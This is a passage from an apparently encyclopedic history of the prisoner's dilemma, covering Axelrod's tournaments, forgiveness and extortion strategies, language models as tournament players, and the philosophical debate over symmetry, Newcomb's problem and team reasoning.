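A lone cooperator cannot succeed in a population of defectors, but a small group can. If *d* is 0.9, two defectors expect 10 points each in total. A tit-for-tat player expects 9 points with a defector and 30 with another tit-for-tat player. If a share *p* of its meetings are with other tit-for-tat players, it does better than the defectors when 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) is more than 10, which means *p* must be more than 1/21, or just under 5 percent. A group of defectors has no such advantage among cooperators, because two newcomers playing each other cannot average more than 3 points each per round, and the cooperators already earn that. Axelrod concluded that cooperation, once established, could resist such invasions, and wrote that "the gear wheels of social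 evolution have a ratchet."

Small fish that eat parasites off larger fish live around reefs and coasts, where the same animals keep meeting, and seem to be absent from the open sea. An organism doesn't need a brain to cooperate in this way. Gut bacteria that are normally harmless can cause infection when the gut is perforated, and Axelrod and Hamilton attributed this to the host's reduced chance of survival. They also suggested that competition between chromosomes might explain why older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down's syndrome, but called part of this idea pure speculation.

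Axelrod's advice to players was:

- Don't be envious.
- Don't be the first to defect.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.
- Don't be too clever.

Axelrod did not claim that tit for tat was always best. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. One reason was a program called Tester, which starts by defecting and, if the other player does not retaliate, settles into defecting every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliated against this pattern, so it averaged 1.5 points a round while Tester averaged 4. According to *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Rapoport himself warned against overstating the merits of tit for tat, which he thought was sometimes too quick to retaliate.

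### How much the entrants mattered

A small example shows how one entrant can change the winner. In ten-round matches, three simple programs score as follows:

| | With tit for tat | With constant defection | With constant cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 | 50 | 74 |
| **Constant cooperation** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

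Constant defection wins. Without the program that always cooperates, tit for tat would win by 39 points to 24.

The first tournament was nearly as sensitive. Leslie Downing's program estimated how the other player responded to its moves, but it initially assumed no response, so it defected on its first two moves. It came to cooperate with tit for tat and one other nice program, which scored about 600 against it, while the other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Without Downing's program, the published scores put the psychologist Rudy Nydegger's entry first with an average of 509 and tit for tat second with 498.

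Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, changed the format instead. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and calculated the result for every possible division. Tit for tat won only 11 percent of the time. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 percent, and the sixth-placed entry, which Amnon Rapoport had co-written, won 25 percent.

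Nice programs won 99.7 percent of these tournaments. They scored almost the same with one another, so a few points could decide a final between them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 against tit for tat's 595, the result if it defects in the last two rounds. The second tournament removed this advantage by hiding when a match would end. Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, which put tit for tat last. This is a weaker criticism, because counting wins treats the prisoner's dilemma as a constant-sum game, and a program that always defects can never lose a match, however few points it earns.

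Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the original entries running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the repeats, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won 31 percent. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but tries to end long exchanges of defections and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. When the researchers added up to four of 209 newer programs to the field, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the tournaments. When they added all 209, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had been trained automatically against other programs.

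Tit for tat therefore did not win by luck, but the programs it faced helped it. Programs in the second tournament cooperated on 75 percent of moves, partly because many entrants had designed them with tit for tat in mind.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's tournaments had no errors in how moves were made or reported. If two tit for tat programs are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other defects in reply, and they then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, however rare the mistakes, over a long enough match the players' average approaches the 2.25 points that two players choosing at random would earn.

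Axelrod knew of the problem. He reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread the other's move, and tit for tat still came first, because many of the other programs were even slower to forgive. But it came sixth of 21 in a later tournament that Christian Donninger ran with a 10 percent chance of error. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1 percent chance of error, Borufsen's program fell to tenth but still finished ahead of tit for tat.

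One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. In 1985 Per Molander worked out how often a player can do this without inviting exploitation, in a strategy now called generous tit for tat. If it forgives a defection with probability *q*, an opponent can take advantage in two ways:

- **Defecting once and then cooperating.** This gains 2 points, followed by an expected loss of 3(1 − *q*), so it does not pay if *q* is at most 1/3.
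- **Defecting every time.** This earns an average of 1 + 4*q* points a round, which is no more than 3 if *q* is at most 1/2.

The safe limit on the rate of forgiveness is the lower figure, one third. The encyclopedia gives 25 percent, but its formula also yields one third. When two players who forgive at this rate fall into alternating defections, there is a one-in-three chance each round that one will forgive, so cooperation usually returns quickly.

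Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund tested these remedies by simulating evolution. In their 1992 study, players responded only to the other's last move. Tit for tat helped drive out defectors, but generous tit for tat then replaced it. In 1993 they let players consider their own last move as well. After ten million generations, 90 percent of the simulations had reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90 percent of these.

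Win-stay, lose-shift also has a weakness, which led Rapoport and Chammah to call it "simpleton" in the 1960s. It cooperates every other round against a constant defector, who alternately earns 5 and 1, an average of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn 3 per round when they cooperate, so if the temptation payoff were slightly larger, a player would earn more by always defecting against the strategy. The economist Bruce Linster ran similar simulations with simple deterministic programs, and no single strategy took over.

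### Why no strategy is secure

Axelrod and Hamilton called tit for tat evolutionarily stable, but they had shown only that no single newcomer could do better than the tit-for-tat players. A newcomer who does equally well can still spread by chance. If no one makes mistakes, a player who always cooperates in a tit-for-tat population behaves exactly like the rest. If there are enough of these players, defectors can exploit them.

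In 1987 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game when the future matters enough. Suppose a few newcomers join a tit-for-tat population, some playing tit for two tats and others defecting in the first round and then playing tit for tat. Tit for tat and tit for two tats earn the same with each other. But tit for tat gets stuck in alternating defections with the players who start by defecting, and earns 25 points in ten rounds. Tit for two tats does not retaliate against the first defection and earns 27, so it spreads. A different mix of newcomers could then displace it.

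The same reasoning applies to constant defection. Cooperation can therefore break down after it is established, contrary to Axelrod's claim that social evolution has a ratchet, and defection can give way to cooperation. A population may still cooperate most of the time, but it need not settle on one strategy.

### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player could control how the gains were divided without the other player's help. For three decades most researchers had assumed this was impossible. Press and Dyson considered a very long match in which one player decides whether to cooperate based only on the previous round.

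Over a long match, Ann switches from cooperation to defection as often as she switches back, give or take one. The average change in her tendency to cooperate from one round to the next must therefore be zero. The change after a given round is her probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if she has just cooperated or minus 0 if she has just defected. Suppose she chooses her probabilities so that, after each of the four outcomes,

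change = *a* × (Ann's payoff) + *b* × (Ben's payoff) + *c*.

Since the left side averages zero, the right side must too, whatever Ben does, so Ann has fixed a linear relationship between their average scores. She can choose any *a*, *b* and *c* that keep every probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose she wants her gain over the 1 point of joint defection to be three times Ben's. She then makes the change proportional to (her payoff − 1) − 3 × (Ben's payoff − 1), and divides by 26 to keep the probabilities within bounds:

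| Last round | (Ann's − 1) − 3 × (Ben's − 1) | Ann's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Ann cooperated alone | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Ann defected alone | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

If Ben always cooperates, Ann averages 3.73 points a round and he averages 1.91. If he always defects, both average 1. Ben can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much, so his best reply is to cooperate every time and accept the smaller share. Press and Dyson called this extortion. Tit for tat belongs to the same family because it also fixes the relationship between the two averages, making them equal.

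Extortion works on an opponent who simply adjusts to earn more, but it does badly when many players use it. When two extortioners meet, each would have to exceed 1 point by three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn exactly 1. An extortioner also earns 1 with tit for tat, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 with each other. With these numbers, extortioners spread among players who always cooperate only until they make up four ninths of the population, because beyond that the cooperators earn more.

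In 2013 Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found in simulations that extortioners do not last, partly for this reason. Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reached a similar conclusion for large populations the same year, but found that extortioners can help cooperation get started by displacing defectors. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that evolution favors related but generous strategies, which accept more than their share of the loss when cooperation fails. When Knight and colleagues added a set of such programs to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous one came first, averaging 2.83 points a round, and tit for tat came fourth.

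### Language models as players

In 2025 several studies entered large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in tournaments modeled on Axelrod's. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used his payoffs and repeated each pairing of players twenty times. The models' advantage over the classic programs grew with the number of rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports seven tournaments in which successful players multiplied, with almost 32,000 decisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The chance that a match would end after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent. With Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium at 10 and 25 percent but not at 75. Google's models exploited opponents who let them, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even where it ruined their scores. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*,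 researchers told the models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and had them write strategies instead of choosing moves. The strategies then played 1,000-round matches, some with a 10 percent chance of error in each move.

These differences between models support the older finding that a strategy's success depends on its opponents and on how long the game is likely to last. They are poor evidence about whether the models reason well. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* named the game in its prompt, and models learn from text that includes decades of writing about it, such as Axelrod's advice. A model that reciprocates may be calculating its best reply or repeating a well-known recommendation, and its score is the same either way. A low score doesn't show that a model is irrational either, since a player who cares about the other's payoff may cooperate even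 when this lowers its own, as some human players do.

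## Whether reason alone can justify cooperating in a single play

Tit for tat works because a player can always respond to the last round in the next one. A single play has no next round, and Luce and Raiffa saw nothing irrational in confessing. Some philosophers and scientists disagree. They accept that each player cares only about his or her own payoff, that the players cannot communicate and that they will never meet again, but argue that reason still requires both to cooperate.

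### The symmetry argument

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport's book *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it runs as follows:

1. Both players are rational, and this is common knowledge between them.
2. The two players face exactly the same problem.
3. Rational people who face the same problem reach the same answer, so the players will make the same choice.
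4. The game can therefore end only in joint cooperation, which pays each player 3, or in joint defection, which pays each player 1.
5. Each player prefers 3 to 1, so each should cooperate.

According to Howard, Rapoport did not press the argument and later favored Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's choices. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended the symmetry argument in 1977 and again in 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) explains that Davis claimed only that cooperation is rational under certain conditions.

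Step 2 excludes the game that Flood and Dresher used. Alchian and Williams had different payoffs, so they could not have relied on the argument without first deciding that the difference did not matter. Step 3 assumes that reason always gives one answer, as arithmetic does. But suppose two people win a prize only if one says heads and the other says tails. They face the same problem, yet they lose if they reach the same answer.

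### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter defended the argument in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He compared the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. He argued that if reasoning settles the dilemma, all rational players will likewise reach the same answer, so each need only ask whether it is better for everyone to cooperate or for everyone to defect. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on.

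He also considered whether superrational players should leave the choice to chance. If both cooperate with the same probability *p*, each earns on average

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

The average payoff rises steadily to 3 as *p* approaches 1, so superrational players should cooperate for certain. The result depends on the payoffs. If T were 10, the average would be 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which is highest when *p* is two thirds, so each player would defect with probability one third.

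Players can also use chance to handle problems like heads and tails. Hofstadter imagined twenty people who are each offered a billion dollars for being the only one to reply. If they all reason their way to the same choice, whether to reply or not, nobody gets the money. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face came up. Exactly one of them would then reply about 38 percent of the time, which gives each person a chance of just under 2 percent of winning the money.

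To see what real people would do, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D once. He would match that choice with those of the other nineteen, and *Scientific American* would pay $5, $3, $1 or nothing for each pairing. Everyone would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to get as much money for themselves as they could, without trying to beat the others and without consulting anyone.

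Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Robert Axelrod defected because he saw no reason to cooperate in a game without further rounds. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice and wanted to cooperate, but defected because he could not affect what anyone else did. The cooperators whom Hofstadter quotes did not use his argument either. One tossed a coin, another did not want an international journal to list him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it.

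Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate, and he later wished his letter had stressed how rational everyone was. All twenty had the same letter and the same payoffs, and Hofstadter thought them about equally bright, but they still disagreed. This counts against applying step 3 to real reasoners, though it does not refute the claim about perfect ones.

One of the defectors, the mathematician Robert Wolf, replied with a dilemma of his own. Twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter would hold back without hesitation, while Wolf would press. As in the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for everyone to hold back, but doing so takes great confidence in the others. A player who cares only about the average payoff should hold back only if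 each of the other nineteen is more than 88 percent likely to do so. Hofstadter admitted that a slight doubt can grow, because anyone who wavers will suppose that the others are wavering too.

### Whether one player can choose for both

In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore recalls that when he misbehaved as a child, his mother would ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His unspoken answer was, "I am not everybody; I am just me." He thinks people who use the symmetry argument make the same mistake as his mother, as did Spinoza and Kant. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he credits Rapoport with inventing the "Symmetry Fallacy."

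The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. The first three steps describe what two rational players do. To decide whether cooperating is rational, Row also has to ask what would happen if she did something else, even something irrational. Suppose defecting is the rational choice. Both players then defect, as step 4 allows. If Row cooperated instead, she would be making a mistake, and nothing in the premises implies that Column would make the same one. Column would still defect, and Row would get 0.

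Luce and Raiffa had already rejected a simpler version of the argument. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, turns their objection into a test of stability. Silence fails this test because a prisoner who has settled on it would do better to switch.

Hofstadter thought this objection rested on a misunderstanding of his argument. He argued that if one player's reasoning leads to a switch, everyone else's does too. He would cooperate even if the other players' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. Likewise, a pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the other envelopes contain, without imagining that their contents have changed.

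But this comparison also helps his critics. The pupil works out the division and only then infers what the others must have written. She does not ask which answer would be nicest if everyone gave it. If the dilemma is like arithmetic, Row must find out which choice is right before she can know what Column will do. She cannot settle which choice is right by asking whether things would turn out better if reason favored cooperation or defection.

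A defender can answer that the dominance argument also gives weight to something that cannot happen. By that argument, Row should defect partly because she would get 5 against a cooperator, yet two players who must choose alike will never reach that outcome.

Some players appeal to Kant to justify cooperating. The writer Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's friends, associated cooperating with the Kantian imperative, though he defected. Kant's rule is to act only on principles that one could will to be a universal law, and it does not depend on predicting what others will do. Collins points out that the rule would not tell guilty prisoners to stay silent. Kant held that lying cannot be made universal, so a prisoner who follows him should answer truthfully about the crime and ignore the district attorney's offer.

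### An exact replica

Ordinary players may reason differently from each other, so philosophers often test the arguments on a case where the players' choices are certain to match. Row plays against an exact copy of herself in an identical room, so whatever she does, her copy does too. Steps 3 and 4 are then true by stipulation, and the only remaining question is whether step 5 follows.

One argument for cooperating is that pairs of replicas that cooperate get 3 each, while pairs that defect get 1 each. A replica never defects while its copy cooperates, so Row cannot get the 5 that makes defection tempting.

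To see the argument for defection, suppose that the copy has already moved and a friend of Row's can see the result. Whichever move the copy made, the friend hopes that Row will defect. It seems odd for Row to cooperate just because she cannot see the copy's move.

Both arguments rest on true statements. Replicas who cooperate do better than replicas who defect, and each cooperating replica would have done better still by defecting if the other's choice had stayed the same. The second statement describes something that never happens between exact replicas, but people often judge choices by imagining alternatives that didn't happen, as when a driver who wore a seat belt asks what would have happened without it.

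If Row could bind herself to cooperate before the copy existed, both sides would advise her to do so, because the copy would inherit the commitment and her decision would cause it to cooperate. The two sides disagree only when the copy already exists and neither player can influence the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which twins cooperated more than strangers did, but these are a poor test of whether people cooperate because they reason from their likeness. There is no sign that the twins reasoned this way, and affection could also explain the result.

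### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that divides people in much the same way, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in a 1969 essay. You are shown two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

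If you take both boxes, you get $1,000 more than the opaque box holds, whatever that is. But people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave $1,000, and leaving it gives the other prisoner $1 million.

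| | You leave the thousand | You take the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **I leave the thousand** | $1,000,000 each | I get $0, you get $1,001,000 |
| **I take the thousand** | I get $1,001,000, you get $0 | $1,000 each |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player is offered $1,000, and taking it counts as defection. He may also receive $1 million, depending on something he cannot influence. In the dilemma this is the other prisoner's choice, and in Newcomb's problem it is a prediction of his own choice.

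Lewis closed this gap in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nor does anyone need to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could serve as one. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica in the same situation and watch. The replica could be an atom-by-atom copy, a computer simulation, or another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

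Lewis showed that the two kinds of reasoning can disagree even if the other prisoner is a poor replica of me, as most are. Let *a* be the probability that the prediction is right if I leave the thousand, and *b* the probability that it is right if I take it. In units of a million dollars, leaving the thousand is worth *a* on average, and taking it is worth 0.001 + (1 − *b*). Leaving it is worth more if *a* + *b* is greater than 1.001, so the average of *a* and *b* must be above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

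Lewis would take the thousand in both puzzles, however alike the prisoners were. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he wrote that people who take one box are moved by the thought that they will be millionaires if they do. He and others who take both boxes ask instead what they would have received had they chosen differently, with the contents unchanged. Critics had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too strange to teach anything about rational choice, and Lewis defended it by replying that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life."

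### Evidence and causation

The two ways of choosing correspond to two theories of rational decision. Under evidential decision theory, a player should weight each outcome by its probability given the player's choice. This is sometimes summed up as choosing the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Under causal decision theory, a player should weight each outcome by how likely the choice is to cause it, and treat anything the choice cannot influence as fixed.

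Howard mentions the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. If God decided long ago who would be saved, and the saved tend to live well, then living well is evidence of having been saved, though it cannot change God's decision. Evidential decision theory, unlike causal decision theory, counts this evidence as a reason to live well.

In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let *m* be the probability that Column's choice matches Row's, whichever choice she makes. For an evidential reasoner, the average payoffs are:

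- **Cooperating:** 3*m* + 0(1 − *m*) = 3*m*
- **Defecting:** 1*m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*

Cooperating is worth more if 3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, or 7*m* > 5, so *m* must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

A causal reasoner treats Column's choice as a fact that Row cannot alter. If *q* is the probability that he cooperates, whatever she does, then cooperating is worth 3*q* to her and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. Defecting is therefore always worth more, by *q* + 1. An evidential reasoner instead uses *m*, the probability that Column's choice matches Row's, and also defects when *m* is below 5/7 but cooperates when it is above. If *m* is 90 percent, for example, she puts cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4.

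The same calculation with letters gives a threshold for any symmetric dilemma, and for each player separately in an asymmetric one:

*m* > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

The threshold varies widely among the games in this history:

| Game | Match needed for an evidential reasoner to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Flood and Dresher's penny game, Williams | 86% |
| Flood and Dresher's penny game, Alchian | 80% |
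| Tucker's handout | 75% |
| Axelrod's and Hofstadter's payoffs | 71% |
| Luce and Raiffa's prison terms | 58% |
| Deutsch's game for imaginary money | 53% |
| Lewis's thousand and million | 50.05% |

Among Hofstadter's friends, each defector made the same choice as 13 of the other 19 players, and each cooperator made the same choice as 5. Neither share reaches 71 percent, so an evidential reasoner who expected people to behave like that group should have defected, like a causal reasoner. Evidential reasoning would support cooperation in Hofstadter's game only if the players were much more alike.

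A player's self-knowledge may weaken the evidence further. If Row and Column share only an inclination, and Row already knows that she is inclined to cooperate, she learns little more about Column from her actual choice. Evidential decision theory might then recommend defecting even when the players are closely matched. This argument fails for exact replicas, because their final choices are certain to match, not just their inclinations.

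Collins uses prison sentences of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years, which also give a threshold of 71 percent, but rejects the calculation because the prisoners' choices are causally independent. Causal independence does not make the probabilities wrong. Two pupils who divide 507 by 13 do not influence each other, yet one pupil's answer is excellent evidence of the other's. To reject the calculation, Collins also needs the claim that only causal influence should count, which is the point in dispute.

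The dominance argument also has a gap. Suppose a student reasons that studying is a waste of time whether she is going to pass or fail. She is wrong because studying affects her chance of passing. An option that is better in every case is the better choice only if choosing it does not affect which case holds. Causal decision theorists take "affect" literally, so they defect even against a replica of themselves. Evidential decision theorists think the reasoning also fails if the choice is evidence of which case holds. Tsai (2017), in *The prisoner's dilemma*, uses the logic of "if" sentences and possible worlds to argue that the case for defecting is unsound.

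The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in October 2025, reports that Giacomo Bonanno and others have put both arguments into formal logic. This has made their hidden assumptions clearer but has not produced agreement.

### Whether the two puzzles are the same

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepted only part of Lewis's claim. He held that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and that only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas. A dilemma needs two players who both prefer one outcome to another, but the usual story about the boxes does not say what the predictor wants. Two strangers may also have no reason to think that their choices are related. Lewis had allowed for such strangers and thought their game could still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, though one without a conflict between theories,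 so the disagreement about them is partly about what to call a Newcomb problem.

Susan Hurley, also writing in 1991, objected that people find cooperation attractive because two prisoners can together bring about an outcome that both prefer and neither can achieve alone, not because of evidence. A person choosing between boxes can't work with the predictor in this way. If Hurley is right, someone could cooperate in the dilemma and take both boxes without inconsistency.

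José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 and 2015 that a prisoner's dilemma cannot have the feature that makes Newcomb's problem hard. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Row must regard all four outcomes as possible. The more firmly she believes that Column will do as she does, the less seriously she can take the two outcomes in which their choices differ, and a player who sees only two possible outcomes is no longer in a dilemma. This objection is strong for exact replicas but weaker for Lewis's imperfect ones, because a prisoner who thinks a match is 60 percent likely must take all four outcomes seriously, and with Lewis's payoffs the two theories still disagree.

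Woodward rejected Lewis's claim that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006). Christoph Schmidt-Petri used the similarity between the two problems to make Newcomb's problem less mysterious. In a talk first given in 2001, he argued that players who maximize their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike, so predicting them takes no supernatural powers. This is true if there is one right way to maximize, but decision theories disagree about that. Philosophers were still debating Lewis's claim in 2023.

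### What the payoffs mean

Many game theorists think the dispute rests on a misunderstanding of the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that the theory evaluates outcomes by the players' preferences, or utilities. On this view, the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, such as loyalty, guilt and the other player's welfare, rather than measuring dollars or years in prison. If Row prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting him, then her T is not greater than her R, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, she prefers the result of defecting whatever Column does, so cooperating is irrational by definition.

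Suppose, for example, that the payoffs are dollars and that Row values each dollar Column gets at a fraction *w* of her own. What she cares about is then:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If *w* is below one quarter, defecting still dominates. Between one quarter and two thirds, the player does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates, so for her the game is chicken. Above two thirds, cooperating dominates. The same dollar payoffs therefore produce different games for a mildly generous player and a very generous one.

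A third of Deutsch's students cooperated in a single play, but they may have been maximizing something other than their winnings. If anyone who cooperates is therefore counted as playing a game other than the prisoner's dilemma, however, experimenters cannot test the prediction that rational players defect by watching what people do. They would have to measure the players' preferences separately, for instance by asking each what he or she would do after learning the other's move.

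The argument from meaning also fails to answer evidential decision theory. Suppose a player would defect if she knew that Column had cooperated, and would also defect if she knew that he had defected. By this test, her preferences are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet when Column is her replica and she does not know his choice, she cooperates, because she thinks that doing so makes it likely that he has cooperated. The payoffs alone do not show that she is irrational. That conclusion also requires assuming that she should ignore the evidence her choice gives her about his, which is what causal decision theorists set out to prove.

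### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different way of reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They work out which combination of moves is best for the pair, and each then does their part. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair earns 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so players who reason as a team cooperate.

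Unlike the symmetry argument, this reasoning does not require one player's choice to be evidence about the other's. It also differs from generosity, as a simpler game shows. Two people each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. High seems the obvious choice, but ordinary game theory has trouble explaining why. Low is the best reply to Low, so both matching pairs are equilibria. Generosity does not help, because a generous player who expects Low should still choose Low. Players who ask what "we" should do see at once that both choosing High is best.

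The High and Low game gives team reasoning some support that does not depend on the prisoner's dilemma, but the dilemma is a harder case. Once the players in High and Low have found the best combination, neither wants to depart from it. In the dilemma, a player who asks "What should I do?" gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. Bacharach thought that whether people see a problem as "ours" or "mine" depends on how it strikes them, not on reasoning. If so, team reasoning explains how sensible people can cooperate without making a mistake, but it gives a person who thinks only as an individual no reason to change.

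The other player may also not be reasoning as a team. In a 1999 paper, Bacharach let team reasoners account for the chance that others will fail to do their part. If the team cares only about the total payoff, that chance makes little difference with the usual payoffs, since even a lone cooperator raises the total from 2 to 5. A team reasoner with only a one-in-ten chance of meeting another would still cooperate, earning 0.3 on average, compared with 1.4 for defecting.

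Sugden's version asks less of the players, who need to cooperate only if they are reasonably confident that the others will do their part. In later work he described the team's aim as mutual benefit, not the largest total. The difference would matter if T were 7, because the pair would then earn 7 when one exploited the other and only 6 when both cooperated. A team that cared only about the total would then want one member to be exploited, which a team seeking mutual benefit would reject. But Sugden's confidence condition brings back a practical difficulty, because his team reasoners need some way of knowing whom they are playing with. So do the people David Gauthier thought it rational to become, who cooperate only with others disposed to do the same.

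## Cooperation between players who can read each other's intentions

Tucker's prisoners sit in separate rooms, and neither can find out what the other intends to do. Since the 1960s, several game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have devised versions of the problem in which a player can learn something about how the other chooses and make his or her own choice depend on it.

### Nigel Howard's metagames

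The game theorist Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically, in a 1966 paper and a 1971 book. He began by letting one player, Column, respond to Row's move. Column then has four rules to choose from:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate Row | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

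If Column chooses after seeing Row's move, always defecting gives Column at least as high a payoff as any other rule, whatever Row does. Row's best reply to that rule is to defect, and joint defection is still the only equilibrium. Hume's two farmers are in this position, since one acts after seeing what the other has done.

Howard then let Row respond to Column's rule. She can answer each of the four rules by cooperating or defecting, which gives her 16 plans. One plan is to cooperate if Column imitates her and to defect otherwise. The table shows that this is her better answer to every rule: 5 against 3 if Column always cooperates, 1 against 0 if he always defects, 3 against 1 if he imitates, and 5 against 0 if he does the opposite. Against this plan, Column gets 3 by imitating, 1 by always defecting and 0 with either other rule. So Column imitates, Row cooperates, and neither can gain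 by changing strategy alone.

Joint cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of this larger game, which Howard called a metagame, and of every higher-level game he built on it. Joint defection is also an equilibrium, because if Row plans to defect against every rule, Column can do no better than defect. Anatol Rapoport supported Howard's theory in a 1967 *Scientific American* article called "Escape from Paradox."

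But a player can imitate a move only after seeing it, and in the prisoner's dilemma the players choose at the same time, so Column can only intend to imitate Row. If he expects her to cooperate, he gets 3 by doing what he intended and 5 by defecting. Row can work this out, so she has no reason to believe him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the players would also have to settle how many levels to consider and which of them should imitate. Nigel Howard (1976) called his solution descriptive, not normative. On that reading, he showed that cooperation can be a stable outcome among people who think this way, but not that reason requires it.

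### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to explain why a rational person would carry out such an intention. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people who care only about their own ends still have reason to accept moral constraints. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always makes the move with the higher payoff. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided the arrangement is fair, and defects against everyone else.

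If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would earn 3 with one another, and straightforward maximizers would earn 1 with everybody. If nobody could see anything, defecting would pay more. Gauthier thought real people were somewhere in between, which he called translucent. His calculation uses three quantities:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
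- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect.
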